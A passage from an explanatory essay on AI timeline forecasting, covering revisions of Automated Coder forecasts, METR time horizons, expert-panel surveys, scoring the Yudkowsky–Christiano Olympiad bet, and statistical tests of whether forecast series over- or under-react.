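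Two changes to Kokotajlo's assumptions explain much of the shift. After new results from METR, he cut his estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4 months. After seeing Opus 4.6, he also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one year.

Extrapolation shows roughly how much this matters. The longest 80% horizon in April 2026 was 1.5 hours, and a working year is about 2,000 hours. Under the old assumptions, AI would take 12 more doublings over 66 months, until autumn 2031. Under the new ones, it would take 10.4 doublings over 41 months, until autumn 2029. About two-thirds of this two-year shift comes from the faster doubling.

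Kokotajlo's median is more than a year earlier than this extrapolation because the group's model allows doublings to get easier and AI to speed up its own development. He may have counted Opus 4.6 twice, since its measured horizon contributed to the faster trend and its impressiveness led him to lower the requirement.

In August the AI Futures Project conceded that relying on time horizons had been a serious weakness. Nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The group therefore added two more anchors, which are quantities it can extrapolate to a level chosen to represent the Automated Coder.

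One measure of coding ability is the revenue of the leading AI developer, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. To use it, a forecaster has to guess how much a company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder. The measure is rather indirect, because revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company devotes to customers.

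The group gives most weight to the other new anchor, coding speed-up, which is how many times faster a company's software engineers work with AI than without it. A simple version of the calculation needs only three numbers:

months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((required speed-up − 1) / (present speed-up − 1))

The formula subtracts 1 because a speed-up of 1 means AI makes no difference. Kokotajlo's medians are a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required speed-up of 20. The extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. The table shows what happens if one of the three numbers changes.

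| Assumption | Months | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | May 2028 |
| Present speed-up is 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Present speed-up is 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Required speed-up is 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

Disagreement about the present speed-up alone therefore accounts for a range of 20 months. The estimate of 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026, and the estimate of 1.2 is the top of the range in a METR study. METR thought its figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff probably overestimate the speed-up.

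The doubling time is no more certain. In Anthropic's surveys, the speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would mean a doubling about every two months. The group lengthens this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview, the model in the later survey, was ahead of the usual trend. But the earlier figure is a median among 30 heavy users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and the later one is an average from a different survey, so some of the rise may come from asking different people. Kokotajlo settled on 5 months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt.

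All three anchors gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasters, because one person chose the parameters for all three. The group admits that its members may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their views. The anchors also share a model of how fast AI will improve, so a mistake in that model would affect all three dates. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the model's forecast was too confident and lowered its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

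### Measuring progress against a scenario

The group also checks its forecasts by comparing real progress with the scenario in *AI 2027*. For each quantity in the scenario, such as a benchmark score or a company's revenue, it calculates how fast the real figure is progressing relative to the scenario's. In August the overall pace was about 70–90% of the scenario's, depending on which measures the group counted and how it averaged them.

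The forecaster divides the scenario's waiting time by the pace to get a date. The group says that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at a pace of 75% and in early 2028 at 60%. Both dates fit a wait of about 20 months in the scenario, counting from its publication in April 2025, since 20 divided by 0.75 is about 27 and 20 divided by 0.6 is about 33. In terms of the shared-speed model, this method attributes early or late arrivals entirely to the general pace of AI rather than to the particular task.

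An average pace can hide a large miss on the most important measure. When the group's score stood at 65%, a critic quoted by Second Thoughts pointed out that the speed-up from AI was at only 17% of the predicted level, while benchmark scores and data-centre construction raised the average. A reply on the same page noted that the leading companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's prediction. Revenue is evidence that AI is useful, but the speed-up of AI research is closer to what the scenario is about.

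Kokotajlo set his August forecast only one month earlier than the model's to account for the pace method. Overall, the group's dates moved slightly earlier that month, a much smaller change than in the spring.

### The November revision

Less than three months later, the group made a much larger revision. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This means that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

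Their main evidence was METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated an overall speed-up of 1.9 and attributed 80% of the extra 0.9 to AI, which implies a speed-up from AI of about 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was less than 4%.

To update the model, the group ran it many times with different settings and kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate. This applies Bayes' rule by simulation, because settings that made the observation more likely were kept more often. In the remaining runs, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. When the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, many of the fastest runs were ruled out and the median moved later. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

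A result this unlikely under the model justifies a large update, but it is also a reason to doubt the model. Filtering assumes that one of the model's existing settings is right. If Anthropic's progress sped up partly because of a one-time change in training, as nostalgebraist suggests, the filter will keep runs in which AI progress is speeding up further AI progress when in reality it isn't. Lifland and colleagues investigated why their model had not predicted the acceleration but reached no strong conclusion.

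Their comparison with *AI 2027* also changed abruptly. In August the estimated speed-up of AI research was well behind the scenario, and in November METR's estimate put it five months ahead. Some of that change may be real progress, but it seems too large for three months, and at least some of it probably reflects uncertainty in both estimates.

### Cotra's ten predictions

In her August 2026 review, Cotra saw faster progress but declined to extrapolate from it. In January she had listed five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. She should have expected AI to do about five of the ten by then, and about three by mid-August if they arrived at an even rate.

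Planned Obsolescence counted about four tasks that AI had done. Besides the two mathematical tasks described earlier, AI had probably made a passable visual novel (a simple story game) and had beaten a Pokémon game, which Claude Fable finished in about 50 hours of play. Four tasks instead of the expected three is a third faster, close to the bottom of Cotra's own estimate of 30–50%. But the difference is only one task, so the count alone is weak evidence about the general pace, even though some of the results in mathematics were far ahead of schedule.

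In January Cotra had also forecast more extreme developments, including when a leading AI company could fire all its human technical staff and slow down by no more than 25%. She didn't think the early milestones meant she should mechanically raise these forecasts, partly because AI has an advantage on tasks that are easy to specify. People she respects had also told her in January that her extreme forecasts were probably somewhat too bullish, so faster progress could make her more comfortable with them without making them too low.

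This position allows for a small update. Suppose milestones are arriving 40% faster than expected, and the distant event was forecast to be 48 months away. Attributing all of the surprise to a faster pace of progress would shorten the forecast to 34 months, while attributing a quarter of it to pace would shorten it only to 44. Someone whose forecasts are as rough as Cotra says hers are might reasonably ignore a four-month change.

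In March, Cotra had responded quite differently to a more direct measurement. After Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, she replaced her median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026 with a guess of over 100. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is much closer to her earlier forecast. The comparison is imperfect because METR has since added harder tasks, and Cotra was imagining tasks like the old ones. Still, it suggests that she may have revised her forecast too much in response to a single noisy estimate.

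### The expert panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on the panel's eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, and repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how much AI will have affected society by 2040.

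The question uses Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Level 9 is comparable to agriculture, and Level 10 to the rise of humans. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose over nine months from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public.

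Some participants changed their forecasts by more than these averages suggest. Over those nine months, about 15% raised their forecast by more than a full level and 11% lowered theirs by as much, so the changes mostly cancelled out. Participants evidently drew different conclusions from the news of that period.

The panel's median dates for AGI were 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, but both assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so the experts' overall probability reaches 50% only when their conditional forecast reaches 62.5% (80% of 62.5% is 50%). That forecast gave a 50% chance by 2050 and 75% by 2065, which puts their unconditional median closer to 2057.

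Experts expect AI to have large effects sooner than they expect AGI. On average, they gave a 35% chance that AI would reach Level 9 or 10 by 2040, while their AGI forecasts imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. So at least some of them seem to think AI could matter as much as agriculture without outperforming top professionals at nearly all non-physical work. A milestone might then change their forecast of AI's impact without changing their date for AGI.

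The panel did worse on a forecast that could be checked quickly. When the survey opened, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. METR published its result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview on May 8, before the survey closed.

The experts' forecast implied a doubling time of about seven months. That was METR's average since 2019, which METR (2026) put at 196 days when it revised its measure in January, but the recent trend was already much faster. The 27 hours in METR's November results is a 50% horizon, so it can't be compared directly with the experts' forecast of an 80% horizon. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 5.5 times its 80% horizon. If the same ratio applied now, 27 hours would correspond to nearly 5 hours at 80%, well above the experts' forecast.

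The experts' next forecast, that the 80% horizon won't reach 8 hours until 2030, is harder to reconcile with any trend. Going from their December 2026 forecast of 3.4 hours to 8 hours takes 1.2 doublings, about as many as they expected in the last eight months of 2026, yet they allowed at least three years for it. Medians from a large group don't have to be consistent with each other, and some experts may foresee a shortage of chips or money. Still, many seem to have chosen a date that felt reasonable without comparing it with their December forecast. Superforecasters said 2028, which implies a milder slowdown.

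### Why similar evidence moved people so differently

Forecasters reacted differently to the same evidence partly because they had different expectations. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) sorted the evidence up to July by whether it had been a surprise. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, had already assumed that time horizons would double every four months, so METR's results didn't change Wiblin's forecast. Kokotajlo had assumed a doubling time of 5.5 months, so the same results were among the AI Futures Project's main reasons for its spring revision.

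Wiblin's timelines did become about a year shorter, for other reasons. Useful AI agents had arrived about a year early, AI companies' revenue had grown very quickly, and Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research. Mythos Preview was three months ahead of the trend, and running AI for longer on each task had proved cheaper than Wiblin had thought. AI was still bad at messy work such as running a shop, which was a reason for longer timelines.

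In May an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Wiblin called this ambiguous and planned to assume that AI would become superhuman at mathematics. Anyone who assumed this in July had less reason than most people to change their AGI forecast when AI solved Navier–Stokes in September.

The forecasts also concern different events. Faster coding is direct evidence about the Automated Coder, but the panel was asked when AI would be able to do nearly every kind of non-physical work, and faster coding is weaker evidence about that. Since August, the AI Futures Project has also assumed that development goes as fast as technically possible, whereas the panel has to allow for regulation, wars and shortages. A forecaster could agree with both the group's 2027 date and the panel's 2050 date, but would have to believe strongly in delays.

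Some of the disagreement has no such explanation. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model and discuss the same evidence, but in the spring their medians for the Automated Coder were two years apart. A reply to a reader of the AI Futures Project attributed the biggest difference outside the model's parameters to "vibes". Kokotajlo feels that current progress in coding agents leads to an Automated Coder in 2027 or 2028, while Lifland feels it will take longer. An explicit model makes it easier to see how a new doubling time changes the date, but its users still have to decide how far to trust the result.

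New evidence could most readily reduce disagreement about how far success on easily checked tasks carries over to other work. METR's November update included some tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that AI was improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the weakness may not last.

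Companies' own data suggest that AI's time horizons are much shorter on their internal work than on METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. In the spring, Greenblatt had thought that horizons on METR's tasks were only two or three times as long as those on AI companies' internal tasks.

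A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If horizons on real work were growing as fast as METR's, they would be only a year and a half behind, which would be a modest reason to move a forecast later. But Naam reports that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. If that continues, the gap will widen, and people who forecast from METR's chart will have to move their dates later by much more than a year and a half.

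## Whether near-term accuracy shows whose long-range forecast to trust

When AI reaches or misses a milestone, the result also scores everyone who forecast it. Few people can judge for themselves whether AGI is more likely to come in 2030 or 2060, so most of them borrow someone else's forecast, and milestones can help them decide whose to borrow. Bayes' rule works here too. The rival hypotheses are that forecaster A has the better picture of AI and that forecaster B does:

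new odds on A over B = old odds × (probability A gave to what happened / probability B gave to it)

### A factor of two for Olympiad gold

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, set up such a test. In 2021 they were arguing about how suddenly AI would transform the world, and they looked for a checkable prediction on which they disagreed. They settled on whether AI would win gold in at least one International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano decided to score as exactly 16%. AI reached the gold standard in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed the outcome.

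Yudkowsky had given the result twice the probability that Christiano had, so a reader who had trusted the two men equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one, or 67% to 33%. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92 to 84 in Christiano's favour, and the same reader should have favoured him by only 52% to 48%. Christiano expressed these stakes in bits, where one bit doubles the odds. Yudkowsky stood to gain one bit and Christiano an eighth of a bit. These unequal stakes were fair because both men thought Christiano was much more likely to win.

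The reader should also account for how the forecasters themselves update. Christiano wrote in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. Suppose a second forecaster, who gave gold a 16% chance, would move from 60% to 65% (both invented figures). A reader who trusts both forecasters equally starts at 42.5%. After the gold medal, the second forecaster gets two-thirds of the weight, and the reader's forecast rises to about 57%. A reader who changed the weights but kept the old forecasts would reach only 48%.

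A commenter on Christiano's post thought a factor of two was far too strong and suggested something like 1.05. Christiano largely agreed. Each forecast came from a few hours' thought, and readers want to know which man has the better model of AI. If there is only a 25% chance that the two forecasts followed from the rival models, and a 75% chance that they were hunches and both models implied about 12%, then averaged over both cases, Yudkowsky's model gave gold a 13% chance and Christiano's gave it 11%. The ratio is about 1.2, which moves even odds only to 54 to 46.

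### What the bet left untested

Christiano expects AI to transform the economy smoothly enough that people can see it coming. World output now doubles about every 25 years. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he predicts that it will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He reasons that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. Yudkowsky expects something more like the atomic bomb, which had no slightly worse version to serve as a warning. He adds that regulation could keep useful inventions such as self-driving cars out of the economy until very late, so output might reflect little of AI's progress even if its abilities were growing smoothly. The two positions overlap, since Christiano gave sudden progress about a one-in-three chance.

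The Olympiad forecast was only loosely connected to this dispute. Christiano said a gold medal would raise his probability of a sudden transformation from 30% to perhaps 50%, and would suggest that he was too sure of his forecasts in general. But he described the bet as mostly a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in. Automated theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate, so the result couldn't show whether extrapolating trends works. Companies had also invested little in it, and a jump in a neglected field is weak evidence about fields where many companies compete. Above all, Christiano's main claim is about economic output, and theorem proving contributes very little to that.

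Yudkowsky and Christiano had tried to find a bet that bore more directly on their disagreement. Yudkowsky listed events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, $10 trillion spent on training one model, and a four-year doubling of the world economy before the world ends. Christiano didn't expect the first two either. He was willing to bet on the third, but Yudkowsky could hardly have won that bet until just before the end of the world.

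AI's gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) isn't clear evidence of sudden progress. DeepMind's systems had scored within a point of gold a year earlier, and Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* argues that existing models already had much of the necessary ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro, released before the contest, solved one of the 2025 problems when allowed four attempts and got substantial partial credit on two easier ones. So gold was a surprise to someone forecasting in 2022, but much less of one to someone forecasting in June 2025.

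Alex Wei, a member of the OpenAI team that reached gold, knew the methods well and still made the same mistake as Christiano. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, he recalls thinking in his first week at the company that gold was "really unlikely in 2025". A low forecast is therefore weak evidence that someone had the wrong theory of AI. Christiano was also more confident that AI would fail a harder test, giving it only a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem in any of the four contests. Every model failed to solve that problem in 2025, but Yudkowsky hadn't given a probability for it, so the result can't show which of the two forecast better.

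### Why one bold hit proves little

Another commenter on Christiano's post gave gold a 30% chance and, when asked why, replied that it was "just an intuition that it will be easier than most think". The formula above gives this commenter nearly four times as much credit as Christiano and almost twice as much as Yudkowsky, and it would have given even more to someone who said 100%.

*Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) uses a formal model to show that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. Results from two laboratory experiments and the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economic forecasters fit the model. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that extreme events are rare, so people who consider all the evidence seldom predict them, while people who overreact to hints predict them more often and are occasionally right.

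For example, suppose 90 out of 100 forecasters are careful and 10 are reckless. A tenth of the careful ones predict a particular breakthrough, and so do half of the reckless ones, who predict breakthroughs half the time anyway. When the breakthrough comes, 14 forecasters turn out to be right, and 5 of them are reckless. Reckless forecasters are a tenth of the whole group but more than a third of those who were right.

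More questions would show which of them forecasts better. If the commenter gave 30% and Christiano gave 8% on five more questions, and the answer to all five was no, the commenter's advantage would be gone. It would take eight such questions to erase Yudkowsky's smaller advantage.

### The 2022 tournament

Judging forecasters by their near-term accuracy requires a large set of questions, and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament comes closer to providing one. Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group had given to four AI results that occurred.

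| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** | |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. Multiplying the four ratios would favour the experts by 65 to 1, but only if the results were independent, and all four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the four results count as about 1.6 independent ones under the rule from the section on question ladders, which reduces the combined ratio to roughly 5 to 1.

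In climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and this time the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The climate experts and the AI experts were different people, but both sets of experts expected more change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate in AI and less accurate in climate technology.

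Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Educated members of the public were 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the median participant.

Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Someone who always predicts no change can have an excellent record on questions like these until something changes.

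The organisers also compared each participant's short-run accuracy with their forecasts of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Accurate participants were, on average, neither more nor less worried than inaccurate ones, so giving the accurate ones more weight would not have favoured either side, even if skill carried over perfectly to long-range forecasts. The data can't show whether it does carry over, because nobody knows yet who is right about 2100.

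The result does not rule out a weak relationship, since a true correlation of about 0.15 could easily go undetected with at most 169 people. The accuracy scores also combine questions about AI with questions about bioweapons, nuclear weapons and energy, so they measure skill at forecasting AI only roughly.

Near-term questions may not have divided the participants enough. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, they agreed much more about near-term AI results than about the risk from AI. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the people most worried about AI made extreme long-run forecasts but not extreme short-run ones. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when those views won't soon be tested. They may be right, but the pattern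 also fits a sincere belief that little unusual will happen until AI becomes very capable. Anyone who holds that belief should make ordinary short-range forecasts, so the accuracy of those forecasts wouldn't be evidence for it.

### When credit should carry over

An accurate near-term forecast should increase trust in a long-range one only to the extent that both rest on the same beliefs. If someone predicted high benchmark scores because computing power was growing steadily, and predicts AGI for the same reason, the scores test that reasoning. They are much weaker evidence about an AGI date that depends on how long it takes to build robots and power plants.

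In a survey of 421 people about AI progress in 2025, half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI found that this half tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those with later dates, but the two groups were about equally accurate (p = 0.39). Someone can expect AGI to arrive late without expecting slow progress on benchmarks. Ege Erdil, who co-founded the company Mechanize and has argued that AGI is several decades away, disagrees with Eli Lifland largely about how much benchmarks mean. If both expect the same score, the result can't show whose long-range forecast to trust.

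Accuracy on one kind of question doesn't guarantee accuracy on another. The survey's median forecast for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. But the median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the true figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of the revenue ranges that forecasters gave with 80% confidence contained the true figure. In an earlier Metaculus tournament, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and, to some extent, overestimated economic indicators, according to an analysis by Open Philanthropy. So the direction of the error varies too much to correct for.

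There is less evidence about whether skill lasts over longer periods. The same analysis, now on the website of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), found no strong sign that forecasts about two years ahead were worse than those under a year ahead. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on changes to national borders. This suggests that expertise can help over decades, but only on some subjects, though the study deliberately chose subjects where change is slow and rare. A review by Open Philanthropy found that most other old long-range forecasts are hard to learn from, because the forecasters rarely stated probabilities and there is often no simple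 rule to compare the forecasts with.

### Whether to trust those who foresaw fast progress

The people who expected fast progress deserve more weight on questions about what AI will be able to do and when. Superforecasters built their reputations mostly on questions about the next year or so, where expecting little change is usually right. That habit led them to underestimate progress on all four AI results in the tournament, and Todd's review of more recent forecasts found the same kind of error. Those who expected faster progress were right about AI, often for reasons they had given beforehand.

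But changing how much weight each group gets has a limited effect. In 2022, experts gave a 9% chance that AGI would exist by 2030, as judged by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and superforecasters gave 1%. A reader who trusted the groups equally would have started at 5%. Favouring the experts by 5 to 1 raises that to just under 8%, and no weighting could raise it above 9%. When every group has underestimated the pace of progress, the reader has to move beyond all of their old forecasts by updating on the milestones directly.

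Accurate near-term forecasts are also only limited grounds for trusting someone's long-range ones. Some people who predicted fast progress in AI expect fast progress in everything, and they would have done badly at forecasting hydrogen. Predicting capable AI is different from predicting its effects on the world. The sceptics in the 2023 study of opposed camps were already about 90% sure that AI would become that capable by 2100. If they had become certain of it and changed nothing else, their forecast of catastrophe would have risen only from 0.12% to about 0.13%. They disagreed with the worried camp about what happens afterwards, which no benchmark has tested.

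Past accuracy also becomes a worse guide to whom to trust when forecasters learn from their mistakes. By spring 2026, the superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had a slightly earlier median date for AGI than the experts. In the institute's later survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, both groups thought AI would more likely than not cause a major harmful event by 2050. The superforecasters' current forecasts deserve less of a discount than their 2022 forecasts, unless they are still making the same error.

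### What the answers in 2030 could add

The tournament's next set of questions resolves in 2030, including the one on whether Bostrom affirms that AGI exists. His answer will depend on how he interprets a vague term. If he affirms it, the result will favor the experts over the superforecasters by a factor of 9. If he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.09 (99% divided by 91%).

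Other questions cover labor force participation in developed countries, the share of US output from software and information services, and US spending on computer research. These should be more useful for judging long-range forecasts because they test whether capable AI changes the economy. If AI in 2030 can do most office tasks but employment and output look much as they did in 2022, people who expected AI to improve on benchmarks before it had much practical effect will deserve credit. The same result would count against Christiano's view that AI's economic effects will appear early, but only if a much more sudden transformation followed.

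The organisers will also be able to check whether the people who were most accurate over three years were the most accurate over eight. A strong correlation would justify trusting good short-range forecasters somewhat further ahead, although eight years is much shorter than the time left until 2100. The organisers will need to look at AI separately from the other subjects, but a single boom or slump could push most of the AI answers in the same direction. The results will come too late for anyone who has to decide now how seriously to take a forecast of AGI in 2028.

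## Checking a series of forecasts for over- and under-reaction

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI by 2040, but if someone has published several such forecasts, we can check whether the revisions make sense together. The check relies on the balancing rule, under which a forecaster's possible posteriors must average out to the prior. The rule applies to every later date as well as to the next piece of news. Someone who gives AGI a 30% chance but expects to give it 40% on average a year from now already has reason to say 40%. Statisticians call a series with no expected change a martingale.

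The most likely direction of the next revision can still be predictable. For instance, Milestone B would probably raise the forecast slightly, but a small chance of a large fall offset this.

The rule also limits how likely a forecast is to change by a large amount. A forecaster at 1% should see at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%. If they saw a 20% chance, those cases alone would contribute 20% of 10%, or 2%, to a forecast of only 1%. In general, the chance that a probability will ever grow by a factor of x is at most 1/x. The same limit applies to the probability that the event won't happen, so someone at 99% should see at most a 10% chance of ever dropping to 90%.

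The chance of repeated swings is also limited. A 20% forecast has at most a two-thirds chance of rising to 30%, and a 30% forecast has at most a seven-eighths chance of falling to 20%, because the probability that the event won't happen rises from 70% to 80%. The chance of ten such round trips in a row is less than half a percent. A forecaster who expects to alternate between 20% and 30% all year, depending on the week's news, is therefore overreacting.

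### Expecting to be more worried later

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied this reasoning to AI in the 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*. Carlsmith noticed that each new model made many people more worried about an existential catastrophe from AI, even when they had expected the model to be about that good. If they could foresee being more worried after the next release, they should have been more worried already.

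In his example, someone thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". Before seeing it, they might put the risk of catastrophe at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, which averages 18%. But if they would really say 50% after seeing a scary smart GPT-6, their forecast today should be 42%. Until they correct it, they will accept bad bets. For example, they would agree now to sell a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe for $30, on the condition that the sale happens only if GPT-6 turns out scary smart. By the time the sale happened, they would think the ticket was worth $50.

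Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In 2021 he put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then at 65%. Together these imply a risk of under 8% if such AI exists. On reflection, he expected to be much more afraid than that once he saw machines outdo people at science and strategy, and he soon more than doubled the 5%. He suspects that people's instincts about future AI don't respond to abstract descriptions, only to seeing it work, much as a soldier can know that war is terrible and still be shocked by it.

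An expected drift is sometimes reasonable, though. In another of Carlsmith's examples, which he credits to Katja Grace, people in a boat think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, they will see a sign saying so after the first mile. A tenth of waterfalls are big enough to kill them, so they put their risk of death at 8%. After a mile, there is an 80% chance that they will see no sign and raise their estimate to 10%, and a 20% chance that they will see the sign and lower it to zero. They should expect to become more worried, even though they will probably survive.

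Someone who thinks AGI is likely but probably safe is in the same position. Each year that AI doesn't stall removes one of the ways the danger might never arise, so their worry should rise for a while, then fall if AGI arrives and proves harmless. But the rise should be small. The people in the boat go from 8% to 10%, and if they go to 50% because of the missing sign, either their old estimate was wrong or their new one is.

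Which number to correct is a matter of judgement. Carlsmith usually trusts his later self, who has more evidence, but someone who is afraid of flying shouldn't adopt in advance the crash probability they will give once on board. He also warns against defending an old forecast just to be consistent. If 0.1% was a careless answer, it is better to admit that and say 10% than to raise the forecast gradually to make the series look reasonable.

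### A test of movement

With enough revisions, we can test a forecaster's consistency without knowing what evidence they saw. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, measure how much a forecast moves by squaring each change and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a consistent forecaster, the two are linked:

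expected sum of (change in p)² = expected fall in p(1 − p)

People should change their minds because they are learning, and learning should on average leave them more certain. For example, someone forecasting whether two coin tosses will both be heads starts at 25%, with an uncertainty of 3/16. If the first coin is tails, they drop to 0%, and the movement is 1/16. If it is heads, they go to 50% and then to 0% or 100%, and the movement is 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

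Suppose a forecaster's probability of AGI by 2035 goes 30%, 45%, 25%, 40%, 30%. The squared changes are 0.0225, 0.04, 0.0225 and 0.01, which add up to 0.095. Uncertainty is 0.21 at both the start and the end, so the forecast has moved without becoming more certain, which is a sign of overreaction.

For a single revision from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is (1 − 2p)(q − p). This difference is positive when the forecast moves towards 50% and negative when it moves away. The test detects forecasts that move back towards 50% too often or too rarely, so its result needs some interpretation.

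| Series | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 45, 25, 40, 30% | 0.095 | 0 | +0.095 |
| 10, 15, 20, 25, 30% | 0.01 | −0.12 | +0.13 |
| 50, 60, 70, 80, 90% | 0.04 | 0.16 | −0.12 |

In Augenblick and Rabin's simple models, overreacting to news or forgetting earlier evidence produces too much movement, while underreacting or sticking to a first impression produces too little. The third series looks like underreaction. The second has the largest positive difference, but its forecaster may also have been too slow, taking four small steps when the first piece of evidence justified going straight to 30%. A more useful check for a series like this is whether each revision predicts the direction of the next.

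A single series is weak evidence either way. A perfectly consistent forecaster could produce the exact numbers in the first row with a probability of up to 26%, if the alternative at each step was that the question would be settled completely. The chance of going through the same loop three times would be less than 2%. By Augenblick and Rabin's formula for a single series, if the forecasts start at 30% and run until the answer is known, we can reject consistency with 95% confidence only if the movement exceeds about 2.5. Their more powerful test pools many series, and they recommend a total movement of at least 3 for it, which would take 32 series with as much movement as this one.

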